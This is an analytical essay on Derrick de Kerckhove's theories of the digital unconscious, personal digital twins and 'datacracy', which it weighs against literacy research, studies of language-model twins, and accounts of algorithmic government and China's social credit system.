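# Derrick de Kerckhove on the digital unconscious, the digital twin and datacracy

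## De Kerckhove's theory of media and his later Italian writing

Derrick de Kerckhove (born 1944) is a Belgian-born Canadian media theorist who studies how the technologies that carry language affect the people who use them. He worked for more than ten years with Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian scholar who held that a medium matters more than the messages it carries. De Kerckhove directed the McLuhan Program in Culture and Technology at the University of Toronto from 1983 to 2008. Since 2007 he has worked largely in Italy and published mostly in Italian. Three ideas dominate that later work, and all of them rest on his older theory about writing and the mind. The *digital unconscious* is what databases hold or can infer about a person that the person does not know. The *personal digital twin* is a data model of one person that can answer, advise or act in that person's place. *Datacracy* is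 government in which data and algorithms make the decisions that people and parliaments used to make.

De Kerckhove came to media theory from literature. According to Fondazione CRC's short biography, *Derrick de Kerckhove*, he took a doctorate in French at Toronto in 1975 and another in the sociology of art at Tours in 1979, and was McLuhan's translator, assistant and co-author. He later taught at the University of Naples Federico II and the Polytechnic of Milan. He became scientific director of Media Duemila, an Italian magazine on digital culture founded in 1983, and of the Osservatorio TuttiMedia, an association whose members include Google, Facebook, the broadcasters RAI and Mediaset, and the Italian federations of publishers and journalists. His main collaborator there is Maria Pia Rossignaud, the journalist who edits Media Duemila.

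*Oltre Orwell: il gemello digitale* ("Beyond Orwell: the digital twin") is a book dated 2020 whose publisher, authorship and contents remain unconfirmed. De Kerckhove's shorter writings deal with the same subject. The fullest is "Risparmio di lavoro mentale" ("Saving mental labour"), a 2021 essay in the magazine Civiltà delle Macchine. The others include interviews and several years of talks and columns for Media Duemila, such as *I giornalisti a difesa della parola* ("Journalists in defence of the word", 2024). Many of these began as addresses to people from the media industry, so they are brief, and in them he asserts much more than he documents.

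### The argument from the alphabet

De Kerckhove's later work starts from the premise that when the dominant medium carrying language changes, language itself changes, and so do the mental habits and capacities of the people who use it. He set this out in a lecture to the Open University of Catalonia, *Los sesgos de la electricidad* (2005) ("The Biases of Electricity"), which divides history into three cognitive eras. In oral cultures, only the human body carries language. Writing fixes language outside the body, where individuals can refer back to it and make it their own. Electricity, starting with the telegraph, moves language at the speed of light and recombines it, first in analogue form, then digitally, and then through wireless devices.

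His reason for putting language at the centre is biological. In his 2008 book *Dall'alfabeto a Internet*, quoted by De Riso, Deriu and colleagues (2014) in *Intervista a Derrick de Kerckhove*, he writes that media affect human nature deeply because they affect language, which is central to how the brain and nervous system process information. Using language leaves traces in the brain, as all learning does, but de Kerckhove's argument needs the stronger claim that the medium that carries language, and not only what people read or learn at school, produces a particular kind of mind.

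De Kerckhove's main example is the alphabet. In a manifesto for Media Duemila dated 11 May 2023, he writes that a reader of English needs only the sounds of the letters and a knowledge of the language to get the meaning from the text. A reader of Chinese, he says, has to know the context to settle what a sign means, and readers of Arabic or Hebrew, whose scripts leave out most vowels, need it even to decipher the words. He concludes that alphabetic reading gives authority to the text. People trained in it, he argues, think in words and look for a ready solution in memory or in a manual, whereas readers of Chinese tend to survey the wider situation before they act.

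He then moves from the script to silent reading. In an oral culture, people use language for exchange with each other. Once they read silently, he told De Riso and colleagues, language becomes internal and mute, and the individual controls it. This opens a private inner space, which he has elsewhere called a mental laboratory for working on complex problems. His example is Montaigne, who preferred his library to society because he could "furnish" his mind there in silence. The novel is part of the same development. De Kerckhove regards it as theatre moved inside the head, with the reader supplying the images.

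The autonomous individual comes last. People who can write can record their own lives, see them as a line with a beginning, a middle and an end, and plan how the line should continue. De Kerckhove traces the idea of a personal destiny to this ability. In the 2023 manifesto he credits Western literacies in particular with promoting cognitive and social autonomy, because silent reading gave people personal control of language. He therefore defines privacy as a mental space in which a person has time to reach a judgment, and ultimately as "the right to think".

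Much of this argument applies to writing in general, since a reader of Chinese can also read silently, keep a diary and withdraw to a library. Only the contrast between scripts is specific to the alphabet, and de Kerckhove overstates it. Most Chinese characters contain a component that hints at the pronunciation, and Chinese readers read a particular language. He cites no study showing that script affects whole views of the world, and says only that the idea makes intuitive sense.

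### Connective intelligence and externalisation

De Kerckhove sees good thinking in the solitary reader, but also in the links between people and machines. He calls thinking done through these links *connective intelligence*, an idea he developed from the French philosopher Pierre Lévy's *collective intelligence*, a pooled intelligence to which everyone contributes. According to Internet Festival's profile *Derrick De Kerckhove*, he differs from Lévy in specifying who the participants are and what role each plays in the network, and in wanting them to meet for a definite goal. The festival presents his idea as completing Lévy's, while Fondazione CRC presents it as both completing and opposing Lévy's.

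He has run seminars that help small groups in companies, governments and universities think together with digital tools. A March 2024 proposal, "crowdprompting", illustrates this approach. An organiser sets a research goal and invites selected experts, and perhaps some non-experts, to put questions to a generative AI model. Individual contributions stay visible, and the organiser keeps the questions that drew the most interesting answers and credits or pays the people who asked them.

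*Externalisation* is the transfer of memory, judgment and other mental work from the mind to devices. De Kerckhove, who shares the term with the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, has changed his mind about how externalisation affects people. In *Il capitalismo ci renderà stupidi?*, Codeluppi (2016) reviewed a short book in which de Kerckhove rejected the American writer Nicholas Carr's warning that constant interruption online makes thought shallow. De Kerckhove argued that Carr considered only cognition and ignored contact with the world through feeling and being, and that human thought matters less now that machines can replace it very well. Codeluppi replied that Carr could still be right about cognition, and that nobody had shown that such a fragmented brain would work effectively.

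By 2021 de Kerckhove had moved much closer to Carr's position. In Civiltà delle Macchine he compared personal computers, which save mental labour, with the machines that saved people physical labour. He counted machine translation and instant access to research as real gains, but warned that people who delegate too much lose the exercise that keeps a mind intact. In March 2024 he described this process in more detail. He argued that people lose skills they no longer need to practise, and that they remember less because they read less. Tracking exposes what they still keep in their minds. With less mental space and less time, they fall back on an echo chamber, or on generative AI that thinks for them. This depletes their *cognitive capital*, his name for the knowledge and skill that an individual carries in the mind.

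He supports this with observations rather than measurements. He says that his own design students read reluctantly or not at all, cites similar reports from other professions, and challenges the reader to find a place 500 metres from home without a phone.

The argument also resembles an old complaint about writing. In *Literacy without Schooling*, the American psychologists Scribner and Cole (1978) recall that Plato's Socrates said learners would rely on external marks and stop using their memories. De Kerckhove describes writing as language placed outside the body, so he has to explain why that transfer produced autonomy and the digital one destroys it. He answers that writing still operates within the individual's mind, whereas a large language model operates from outside the body. The phone has also begun to take over judgment as well as memory, while a book leaves its reader to decide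 what to make of it.

### Three stages of digital change

In a text dated 14 December 2023, de Kerckhove divides the digital transition into three stages, each with a precise starting date. *Penetration* began on 1 January 1983, when the forerunner of the internet adopted the protocols still in use. Digital technology then spread slowly through a culture that large television channels still dominated and, in his view, held together. *Transformation* began on 29 June 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone. Anyone could now publish from a pocket device, which also gave others access to its user. Social media split the public into echo chambers, and algorithms started to steer what people bought and how they voted. *Hybridisation* began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. In this stage, AI takes control of language, a human characteristic, while people who follow algorithms take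 on some characteristics of machines.

Three weeks earlier he had labelled the stages differently, calling the second *conversion* and describing the third simply as AI taking control of people's lives. In that version he also says that externalisation starts with the mobile phone, as memory passes into the device and digital assistants begin to share in decisions. The dates mark a network standard, a device and a piece of software, and he gives no measure of mental change that would show a break at any of them, so they work best as a timeline of what people were able to hand over.

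### The evidence from the Vai

Psychologists can test whether a medium of language shapes the mind, but for a long time they tested it badly. In the 1960s Patricia Greenfield compared schooled and unschooled Wolof children in Senegal. The schooled children more readily sorted objects by different attributes and explained their choices, and she attributed this to written language. But children learn many things at school besides reading, so Scribner and Cole looked for a place where people learned to read without going to school. They found one among the Vai of north-western Liberia.

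The Vai had invented a script for their own language about 150 years earlier. Between 20 and 25 percent of Vai men could use it, and they passed it on without schools or professional teachers. Scribner and Cole gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 adults, including sorting and reasoning tasks like those earlier researchers had based their claims on. People with more schooling did better on these tasks, but people who could read the Vai script did no better than people who could not read at all.

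The two psychologists then tested a narrower idea, that literacy makes people better at analysing language. They asked participants to explain grammatical errors, define words, distinguish names from things and reason from syllogisms. Vai readers did slightly better on some of these tasks. But doing well on one task hardly predicted doing well on another, which suggests that the tasks did not draw on a single general ability.

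Scribner and Cole found strong effects only when they based their tests on what the Vai did with their script. The Vai used it most often to write letters, so Scribner and Cole taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it, once face to face and once in a dictated letter. Men who could read Vai gave far more of the necessary information than those who could not, and they almost always began by saying what sort of game it was, just as Vai letter writers begin by stating their business. Another test drew on the difficulty of reading the script, which has no spaces between words and does not mark tone, so readers say strings of syllables aloud in different ways until they make sense. Advanced readers understood spoken sentences better than anyone else when the sentences were broken into syllables, but had no advantage when they were broken into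 words.

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy has psychological consequences, but that these are closely tied to the particular things people do with it. On every task, some people who could not read also scored high. Their full account, *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), covers more than 1,000 people tested over four years.

### Technological determinism

Scribner and Cole objected more broadly that theories of literacy treat its effects as inevitable, as if an alphabet would affect minds in the same way in every culture, regardless of what people used it for or what institutions surrounded it. This is a form of technological determinism, the view that a technology by its own nature determines how people think and how societies develop.

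Some of de Kerckhove's claims give his critics grounds for their objections. He calls the linear sense of time that came with the alphabet irreversible, and in the 2021 essay he predicts that the logic of automated social control now found in China will impose itself on the West. But the same essay treats culture as a cause alongside technology, explaining the Chinese case by four thousand years of communal culture and the Western interest in digital twins by individualism. He also argues for regulation, and in June 2023 he wrote that societies eventually recover a balance after technological upheavals. He seems to believe that media create strong tendencies but do not make outcomes inevitable. He never says how much influence he attributes to the medium and how much to culture.

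A defender of the alphabet thesis can answer the Vai findings with details from the study. The Vai script is a syllabary, not an alphabet, and it leaves so much unmarked that readers have to reconstruct words aloud. It therefore offers little of the effortless silent reading on which de Kerckhove's argument depends. This is a good reply, but it leaves the thesis about the alphabet untested. Scribner and Cole also did not measure privacy or autonomy.

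The Vai also used their script for few purposes, mainly letters, business ledgers and lists of funeral gifts. Scribner and Cole expected that where people used writing in many complex ways, the specific skills would add up to something like a general ability. Writing may also affect a civilisation over centuries differently from how it affects one person who learns to read. Both replies save a version of the thesis, but they attribute much of the effect to the uses of writing, the schools and the accumulated books, which makes it a theory about what societies do with media rather than about media themselves.

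The same findings bear on externalisation. If practice builds narrow skills, giving it up should weaken only those skills. A driver who follows satellite navigation would lose the ability to find the way, but not the ability to weigh a political argument. De Kerckhove moves very quickly from one kind of loss to the other, as when he asked an audience of journalists in November 2023 how people with empty heads would judge the information that reaches them. His concern is probably partly justified, since judging a news report takes some knowledge of its subject. But the loss would then depend on what a person no longer knows, and he would have to show it subject by subject.

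## The digital unconscious and the personal digital twin

People who hand their memory over to devices leave a record that others can read. De Kerckhove uses the term "digital unconscious" for the part of this record that its subject does not know. In a March 2018 column, he defined it as "everything that is known about you and that you do not know". He says he first raised the idea in 2012, but it drew wide attention in the month of the column, when the press reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used Facebook users' data to influence voters.

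In an earlier interview, *Non serve nascondersi, vergogna e trasparenza saranno il nuovo capitale sul web* (Carbone, 2014), de Kerckhove defined the digital unconscious more broadly, as everything that *can* be known about a person and is already "virtually" present in big data, without that person's knowledge or access. This includes what somebody could find out by running the right analysis, whereas the 2018 definition covers only what somebody already knows. In October 2018 he used a similar phrase in a different sense, comparing big data as a whole to a collective digital unconscious, a latent store of information that anyone can draw on. His argument about individuals does not depend on this collective sense.

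As an example, de Kerckhove described a program called Digital Mirror in a talk in Pistoia in May 2014 (Margagliotta, 2014, *Derrick de Kerckhove: la Rete e le sue vie di uscita*). An employer could use it to follow employees over a long period and see how easily they make friends, how they react to conflict, whether they delegate and whether they can lead. Any of these findings might surprise the employees, who would have no way to see them.

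### Forgotten records, unseen records and inferences

The definition covers several different things, which a phone's location history can illustrate. Suppose a woman's phone has logged her position every few minutes for five years. One entry places her at a clinic one afternoon in the second year. She knew this at the time but has since forgotten it, so reading the log would only remind her of it.

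The same log contains exact coordinates, times and the names of nearby wireless networks, and one of her apps may have sold a copy to an advertising company. She can't remember any of this data because she has never seen it.

An analyst could also compare the log with a map and conclude that she has left her partner, changed her religion or started looking for another job. Until somebody makes that comparison, databases contain only the material for these conclusions, not the conclusions themselves.

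A search tool would be enough for the forgotten visit, but the unseen records call for disclosure. Even full disclosure would not tell her what an analyst could infer. To deal with those inferences, she would need similar tools of analysis or a right to contest the conclusions. In November 2014 de Kerckhove asked for something similar. He wanted an international law giving people the right to know the data and profiles that others hold on them, and an application that would let them follow their own "digital person". He asked why he could not have such an application if industry had access to his data, though he added that he was probably asking too much.

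European law has since met part of the request. Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation has allowed people to see and correct the personal data that organisations hold on them. It does much less about conclusions that nobody has yet drawn from that data. De Kerckhove had little faith in the regulation. In March 2020, when he expected governments to impose surveillance against the coronavirus, he dismissed it as one of the "fantasies of democracy".

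Inferences can also be false. The woman may have gone to the clinic to deliver a parcel. In that case nobody *knows* anything about her health, but an insurer who believes the inference could still charge her more. De Kerckhove told Carbone that no secret resists digital penetration, which makes it sound as if the data always show the person accurately. His definition needs to allow for error. A mistake in a hidden profile is particularly harmful because the one person who could correct it cannot see it.

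### The comparison with Freud

De Kerckhove told Carbone that the digital unconscious could shape people's political, social and personal choices as much as the unconscious Freud discovered. In 2019 he went further and wrote that it would govern their lives more than anything Freud or Jung had imagined. In 2014 he had proposed treating it with a "digital psychoanalysis" that would give people the tools to access their data.

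Freud held that the mind represses ideas, keeping them out of awareness, because they are painful or unacceptable. A repressed idea remains active. It returns in dreams, slips of the tongue and symptoms, and the patient resists when an analyst gets near it. Freud distinguished repressed ideas from preconscious ones, which a person is not thinking of at the moment but could recall. The forgotten clinic visit might be repressed or preconscious, depending on why she forgot it. The coordinates are neither, because they never entered her mind. A password, a contract or a trade secret keeps her from seeing them.

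The treatment differs too. Freud warned that telling patients what they have repressed does not by itself lift the repression. Digital psychoanalysis would end a woman's ignorance of her data just by letting her read her file, but the company would still have the file and could go on using it to influence her.

The comparison with Freud's unconscious works better for effects, because in both cases people act under influences they cannot report. De Kerckhove's example, from May 2018, is that Google's answers depend on the profile of the person asking. Researchers could measure this influence by comparing people who receive personalised results with people who do not. He cites no such study, so his claim that the digital unconscious is stronger than Freud's is so far unsupported.

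De Rosa (2021), in *Dall'analogico al digitale. Su inconscio e linguaggio nell'era dei Big Data*, questions the project of finding digital equivalents for the subject and the unconscious. She asks under what conditions such equivalents would be possible, and considers the limits of natural language processing, the automatic analysis of text and speech, when it is applied to the psyche. A collection of someone's messages, for example, preserves her words but not what they meant to her or what she decided not to write, and an analyst works largely with those meanings and omissions. Software could perhaps detect from the messages that she is anxious, but they would still be distinct from the anxiety itself.

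De Kerckhove can give up the equivalence with Freud's unconscious and keep most of his argument. If companies can use hidden data to predict and steer behaviour, the data matter whether or not they contain anything like a wish. But his argument then becomes a theory of unequal access to information, and Freud contributes little to it beyond a memorable name.

### Privacy as a place to think

Data protection law tries to correct unequal access, and most people would call that privacy. De Kerckhove also sees privacy as a mental space, so he calls it a right to think. In September 2023 he wrote that this space often needs silence, and that its size depends on what a mind contains and what its owner does with the contents. Privacy therefore goes beyond the right to be left alone. In March 2024 he complained that governments worry about losing privacy without knowing what it is. He wrote that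 it gives people a minimum of psychological resistance.

He thinks that externalisation and tracking both weaken this resistance. Externalisation empties the mind, and tracking makes the "membrane" around what is left too porous to matter. Data protection can do nothing about the emptying, because ending the tracking would not restore the mind's contents.

The claim about tracking needs another step, because a woman whose diary the police have read can still think. Her judgment suffers if somebody uses the diary to manipulate her, or if she stops writing honestly because she expects a reader. Both dangers are real, but they depend on what the readers do, which laws can restrain. De Kerckhove treats a problem for schools and a problem for the law as one, which makes the loss sound more complete than it need be.

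In the 2014 interview he had also been much readier to give up privacy. He thought transparency was impossible to resist and saw no point in trying. People would have to have nothing to hide, as in ancient oral cultures, and shame before others would replace private guilt. He wanted a new ethics for people whom everyone could see. His later defence of an inner space fits better with his theory of silent reading, but he does not say what made him change his mind, or whether he thinks he has.

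### From spacecraft to persons

In February 2019 de Kerckhove wrote that people would presumably be able to consult their digital twin, whereas the digital unconscious is out of their control. On this view, the hidden data would become a twin if the person they describe could access them. He had used the term differently in May 2018, when he said that everyone already has several twins, meaning the profiles that companies compile.

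The idea of the digital twin comes from engineering. In a March 2021 essay, de Kerckhove traced its history to NASA, whose engineers in the 1960s used models on the ground to follow spacecraft they could not reach. He credits Michael Grieves, an American professor, with naming it in 2002. Manufacturers adopted the method because a model that receives data from a working machine lets them test a change or foresee a fault without touching the machine.

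In medicine, the digital twin has been extended to the human body. Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, trained its software on more than 250 million images, reports and other records to model the hearts of individual patients. A doctor can try a treatment on the model and see the result before treating the patient. A Swedish consortium hopes to model an individual patient's disease, test thousands of drugs on the model by computer and give the patient the best one.

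De Kerckhove expects the smartphone to be the first twin of a whole person, an idea he got from Roberto Saracco, an Italian engineer he worked with at IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers. The phone already records health readings, purchases, searches and journeys, but separate companies hold the data. A personal twin would combine these records with a lifelog, a continuous recording of everything the person does. He admitted in 2021 that this was still a long way off. But he predicted that such a twin would remember and know much more about people than they do themselves, and he left open the question of who would then run their lives.

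### From describing to deciding

A doctor uses a heart model to answer a question and then makes the decision, whereas the personal twin that de Kerckhove imagined in October 2021 would also carry out tasks for its owner. It would check whether online friends are trustworthy, delete useless messages and send birthday greetings. It would advise on buying an electric car, find the best divorce lawyer and a compatible partner, sell things to suitable acquaintances, and go to parties with the twins of its owner's friends and report back. Some of these tasks require only information, but others depend on predicting what the owner would want, and selling or socialising on someone's behalf requires permission to act.

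He had described the same progression two years earlier, using the example of Wendy Mitchell, a writer with dementia. Mitchell asks Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, what day it is and relies on it to remind her to take her evening medicine. This help keeps her independent, and she has decided what to use it for. De Kerckhove then imagined someone confused by several health insurance plans who lets Alexa choose one, and later systems that choose a family's car and the children's schools.

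In May 2019, de Kerckhove suggested that people will let this happen because they will not notice it. In his view, the inner self is a product of alphabetic reading, so it is as artificial as anything digital technology may produce, and it is now moving into a combination of body and machine. He expects people to go on feeling like themselves, just as someone with an artificial hand comes to treat it as part of the body, so they will never feel that they have abdicated. He presents this as his own opinion and says he is open to other views.

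The analogy between an artificial hand and a recommended insurance plan is weak. An artificial hand does what its owner intends, and the owner notices at once when it fails. Someone who accepts a recommended plan may never learn that another would have been better, or that the seller paid for the recommendation. People could plausibly give up a decision without feeling the loss. But the danger comes from the interests of whoever supplies the advice, which cannot be inferred from how the self feels.

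De Kerckhove addressed those interests in the newspaper La Stampa in 2020, when he suggested that people "hijack" assistants such as Alexa so that the twin serves its owner. The aim is sound, because a shop that runs an assistant has a reason to make it recommend the shop's own products. But changing whom the assistant serves would take more than new instructions. The twin's owner would have to control the software and the place where it runs, and obtain the data that other companies hold. Without that data, the twin would have less information about its owner than the shop has.

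### Ownership, correction and switching off

In the e-book *Digital Twins*, which grew out of a September 2021 IEEE webinar, De Kerckhove, Henz and Saracco discuss *cognitive* twins, which reproduce a person's knowledge and add to it from outside sources. They recognise that this distorts the original idea of a twin as a faithful mirror. In Saracco's account, the person and the twin eventually become inseparable, in that neither performs as well alone.

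De Kerckhove's part deals with social and ethical effects. He opens by putting questions to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. According to the e-book's introduction, his questions visibly influenced the answers, but a person's answers also depend on the question. He then contrasts digital twins in the West and the East, as he did in his 2021 essay in Civiltà delle Macchine, and compares the personal twin with China's social credits.

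Saracco uses the example of a medical examination to discuss who owns data. He argues that the results belong to the patient and that what the doctor learns from them belongs to the doctor. But a laboratory could also claim a share in the data, and digital processing makes ownership harder to determine. A personal twin could give people better control of their data or make them easier to exploit, depending on who runs it.

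His example from the pandemic shows that a twin can act against its owner as well as for them. The twin monitors symptoms and movements on the owner's own device, warns of infection nearby and recommends precautions. If the owner ignores the rules, the twin flags this and the owner loses anonymity. Saracco likens this to a speed camera, which checks every car but identifies only the drivers who break the limit. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people carry the twin with them and confide in it, which they don't do with a speed camera.

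De Kerckhove and colleagues distinguish an employer's digital twin of an employee from the employee's own, and suggest that the two could exchange data. The two twins could easily differ, for instance on whether the employee is good at leading a team. If the employer uses only its own twin to assign projects, employees gain little by correcting theirs.

De Kerckhove told Carbone that people should have the right to draw their profiles as they see themselves, including the profiles that governments and companies use. But he values the twin because it contains information that its owner does not know, and an owner who deleted every unwelcome finding would be left with a flattering profile. It would make more sense to let people correct facts and challenge inferences, and to keep a record of both.

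Switching a twin off is no simpler, because the companies that supplied its data would still have their copies. After a person dies, somebody else has to decide when a program modelled on them should stop. In 2018 de Kerckhove described how Replika, a conversation program, grew out of the messages its creator had exchanged with a friend who died. He asked whether it was right to share with a machine emotions once shared with a human being.

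### Wyndham Lewis's earlier version

*The Art of Being Ruled (de Kerckhove 3)*, a post on the blog McLuhan's New Sciences, argues that the British writer and painter Wyndham Lewis had already identified the twin in 1926, and that McLuhan took up the point in a 1944 essay. Lewis described how a man could be made to feel acutely that he was an American, then a young American, then a college-educated dentist from a particular school. Each label adds to a chain that anyone who understands "the wires" can use to control him. The blogger accepts that computers collect such information more efficiently, but thinks the decisive change came earlier, when society began to use this information to measure the meaning and worth of a life.

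The charge is a good one against any claim that controlling people through categories is new, and de Kerckhove, as McLuhan's collaborator, could hardly dismiss its source. Lewis anticipated the profile, but the method he describes works only if the dentist *feels* his labels. A digital profile can be used on people who don't know what it contains, and it can single out one dentist from all the others. Lewis also says nothing about a twin that might act on the dentist's behalf.

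### How closely language models copy people

Researchers have begun to build simple personal twins with language models, which tests part of de Kerckhove's prediction. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then gave each transcript to a model and asked it to answer as that person would. On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, the model's answers matched the person's about 69 percent of the time. When the people answered again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers about 81 percent of the time, so the model was 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves.

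Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) got a much less favorable result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. They built twins from answers to some 500 questions by members of a panel of about 2,000 Americans, then compared the twins with the people on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies. The correlation between the twins' and people's responses averaged about 0.2, which accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. Detailed personal data helped the model rank people against each other, but did little to help it predict a particular person's exact answer.

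The two results are less contradictory than they look, because many people give the same answer to a survey question. A twin can therefore agree with its original fairly often just by giving the most common answer. Correlation measures whether the twin captures what sets one person apart, which it must do to find that person a compatible partner. Both teams used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may do better.

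Both experiments measure whether a twin can reproduce what people say about themselves, so neither tests de Kerckhove's boldest claim, that the twin knows people better than they know themselves. To test that, researchers would have to ask people and their twins to predict the same choices, then compare the predictions with what people chose. Even if the twins' predictions were more accurate, they would only show what people were going to do, not what they should do. Choosing a child's school, for example, takes judgment, which de Kerckhove himself listed in October 2018 among the human capacities that limit what should be programmed.

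## Datacracy, or government by data

De Kerckhove expects societies to let programs make public decisions as well as private ones, such as where a family sends its children to school. He calls the result "datacracy." In *Dittatura dei big data*, a review of an Italian essay collection that took the word as its title, De Matteo credits him with introducing the term.

De Matteo describes a system in which the power that comes from collecting and managing data grows until it replaces governments. De Kerckhove usually means governments that adopt the data themselves. In February 2019 he defined datacracy as government by algorithms, which he explained as data analysis that supports policies and rulings. In *Datacrazia*, an essay for the insurance group Unipol, he goes further, writing that algorithms already control government, "the management of bodies" and perhaps of minds, and that it is conceivable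 politics will one day run automatically. A ministry that consults a traffic forecast before building a road fits the 2019 definition, but it fits the Unipol description only if the forecast determines whether the road is built.

His fullest account of datacracy is an interview with the Brazilian communication scholar Magalhães (2018) in *E quando todo poder emanar dos dados?* ("And when all power emanates from data?"). The title plays on the Brazilian constitution, which says that all power emanates from the people.

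### Description, forecast and provocation

De Kerckhove told Magalhães that people already delegate their cognitive and even emotional capacities to artificial intelligence, and that algorithms already dominate the world. Governments have delegated some decisions, as Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows. From 2015, the Australian government sent welfare recipients demands for money after a program compared the income they had reported with an average taken from their annual tax records. The averaging was unlawful, and the government later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars. But the case counts against the claim that algorithms dominate, because officials had chosen the rule that the program applied and withdrew it after recipients went to court.

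He also predicted that rulers will themselves come under the rule of big data, and that their presence is only a step before "their total disappearance". For that to happen, parliaments would have to lose the ability to take back what they had delegated, and he doesn't explain how. An earlier forecast of this kind went wrong. In March 2020 de Kerckhove predicted that if Covid-19 was not under control by the summer, all Western governments would place their populations under Chinese-style surveillance, and that none would ever give privacy back. Italy instead introduced Immuni, a voluntary contact-tracing app, which he urged people to download that June. The government shut it down at the end of 2022.

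In the interview, de Kerckhove calls datacracy a hypothesis and "a provocation", though not a joke. A provocation can make people notice a danger, but no event could refute it. Where he names a country or a date, it is fairer to treat the claim as a forecast and judge it by whether it comes true.

Then he asks whether datacracy might be better than democracy. He had asked almost the same question in 2016, but then he compared datacracy with *democratura*, an Italian blend of "democracy" and "dictatorship" that he applied to Singapore's strict rule. It would be much easier to improve on that than on democracy. His answer varies. In May 2018 he suggested that datacracy could redistribute wealth and prevent another Trump or Brexit. That October he said he would not like democracy to move towards it, and he told Magalhães that it was a dictatorship of data. His May suggestion depends on Brexit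 being the kind of mistake a machine could detect. A program might estimate what leaving the European Union would cost, but data could not settle British voters' disagreement about how much self-government was worth.

### Starlings, free will and self-knowledge

Magalhães asked what sort of society would follow. De Kerckhove replied that no past era is comparable, so the only comparison is with the societies of ants, bees and starlings, whose members respond strictly to a group order. He admitted the example was unpleasant, and said that people's absolute ownership of themselves was bound to disappear.

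The biology fits his argument less well than he thinks. *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behavior Depends on Topological Rather than Metric Distance* (Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues, 2008) reports that each starling in flocks filmed over Rome adjusts to its six or seven nearest neighbours. It receives no order from the flock as a whole. Honeybees looking for a nest do something closer to debating. Thomas Seeley's *Honeybee Democracy* (2010) describes how scouts inspect possible sites, dance to advertise the ones they have found, and recruit others who go and look for themselves. The swarm usually chooses well because many bees check independently, and people who all accepted the same program's decision would lose that check.

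When people ask de Kerckhove whether datacracy threatens free will, he answers that free will is a very useful invention of literate culture. He says it rests on the illusion that a person is contained within the body, a claim that extends his theory of silent reading. But people also invented money and law, and both have real effects. The origin of the idea of free will does not settle whether people can weigh reasons and act on them. A court that excuses a man because someone held a gun to his head relies on that ability, whatever the history of the concept.

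He also relies on it when he gives advice. He quotes the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, who recommends the old rule "know yourself" because people who know themselves better than the algorithms do will still make better choices and keep some authority. De Kerckhove adds that freedom means becoming aware of the self's new, virtual extension and acting from there. This is sensible advice for a shopper or a voter, but it concedes too much as a defence of democracy, since it makes people's authority depend on predicting better than a machine does. People who understand themselves badly still have a right to vote. Introspection also cannot reveal what a database holds about them, which they do not know by de Kerckhove's own definition of the digital unconscious.

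### What democracy would lose

Technocracy, or rule by experts, is much older than datacracy and also justifies power by knowledge, but an expert can usually explain a recommendation to a parliament and can resign over it. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff (2019) argues that companies take human experience as free raw material, turn it into predictions of behaviour and sell these to other businesses. Their aim is revenue, and they can pursue it under an elected government. De Matteo's definition of datacracy is close to this, because power passes to whoever holds the data. De Kerckhove tends to blur that question of ownership, as when he suggests to Magalhães that the algorithm, in the end, "is us". The people who supply the data do not decide what a company optimises.

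The term closest to de Kerckhove's "datacracy" is "algocracy". John Danaher (2016), an Irish legal philosopher, uses it in *The Threat of Algocracy* for government organised by computer algorithms. He argues that good results alone do not make a public decision legitimate, because it binds people who disagree with it. Those people must also have some way to take part in the procedure and understand its reasons. Some algorithms work in ways that people cannot follow, even when they perform well. The more a government relies on them, the less people can take part in its decisions or understand them, and the weaker its claim to obedience becomes. Danaher distinguishes this opacity from hidden data collection, which a government could remedy by asking for consent.

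On this argument, a country could keep its elections and get better roads and hospitals, yet a woman refused a benefit would no longer be able to learn the reason, reply to it, or help change the rule. Participation and comprehension can also occur separately. Residents can understand a published table of points that they had no say in writing, and voters could approve a system in a referendum without understanding it. Democracies already fall short on both counts, since few citizens can follow a central bank's forecasting model. Danaher worries that algorithms would worsen these shortfalls and remove the people whom a parliament could question about them.

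In February 2019 de Kerckhove imagined a political system in which voters would have to prove that they were informed and competent. Data analysis would assess them, and their level of competence would determine their access to decisions. Those who qualified would form an electronic version of the *boule*, the council of 500 in ancient Athens. But by the classical period Athens chose its councillors by lot, which gave ordinary citizens a turn at governing. In de Kerckhove's version, an algorithm would choose the electorate, and the people it excluded could not vote against their exclusion.

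### China's social credit

According to Magalhães's introduction, media reports said that China would rate all 1.3 billion of its citizens by 2020. De Kerckhove had written much the same in March 2018. The reported system resembles the one in "Nosedive", the episode of the series *Black Mirror* that he praises in the interview. In the episode, everyone has a public rating, and a low one ruins lives.

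China has not built such a score. The State Council's 2014 plan for a social credit system set targets for 2020, but these concerned laws, records, and rewards and penalties across many fields. Vincent Brussee (2023) shows in *Social Credit* that the plan was followed by a fragmented collection of government databases and blacklists, many aimed at companies. The best-known blacklist belongs to the Supreme People's Court, which since 2013 has named people who fail to obey a judgment, usually to pay a debt, even though they are able to. People on the list cannot buy air or high-speed rail tickets. Some cities experimented with points for residents, and Rongcheng, on the east coast, started each resident at 1,000. Sesame Credit, which de Kerckhove cites as an example, was a private company's voluntary scheme.

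The party and the government set the system's goals, and judges and officials make most of the decisions. After local authorities had extended the system to minor misconduct, the State Council told officials in December 2020 to base records and penalties on laws, regulations or central policy. Debtors can ask a court to correct the blacklist. This can help if there was a clerical error, but it is much less useful against the party, which controls the courts.

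In September 2021 de Kerckhove wrote that the Chinese are perfectly at ease under the direction of algorithms and social credits. Genia Kostka's *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (2019) provides some support for this claim. She surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users, and 80 percent approved of social credit systems. But people may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey, and many respondents saw the systems as protection against dishonest businesses.

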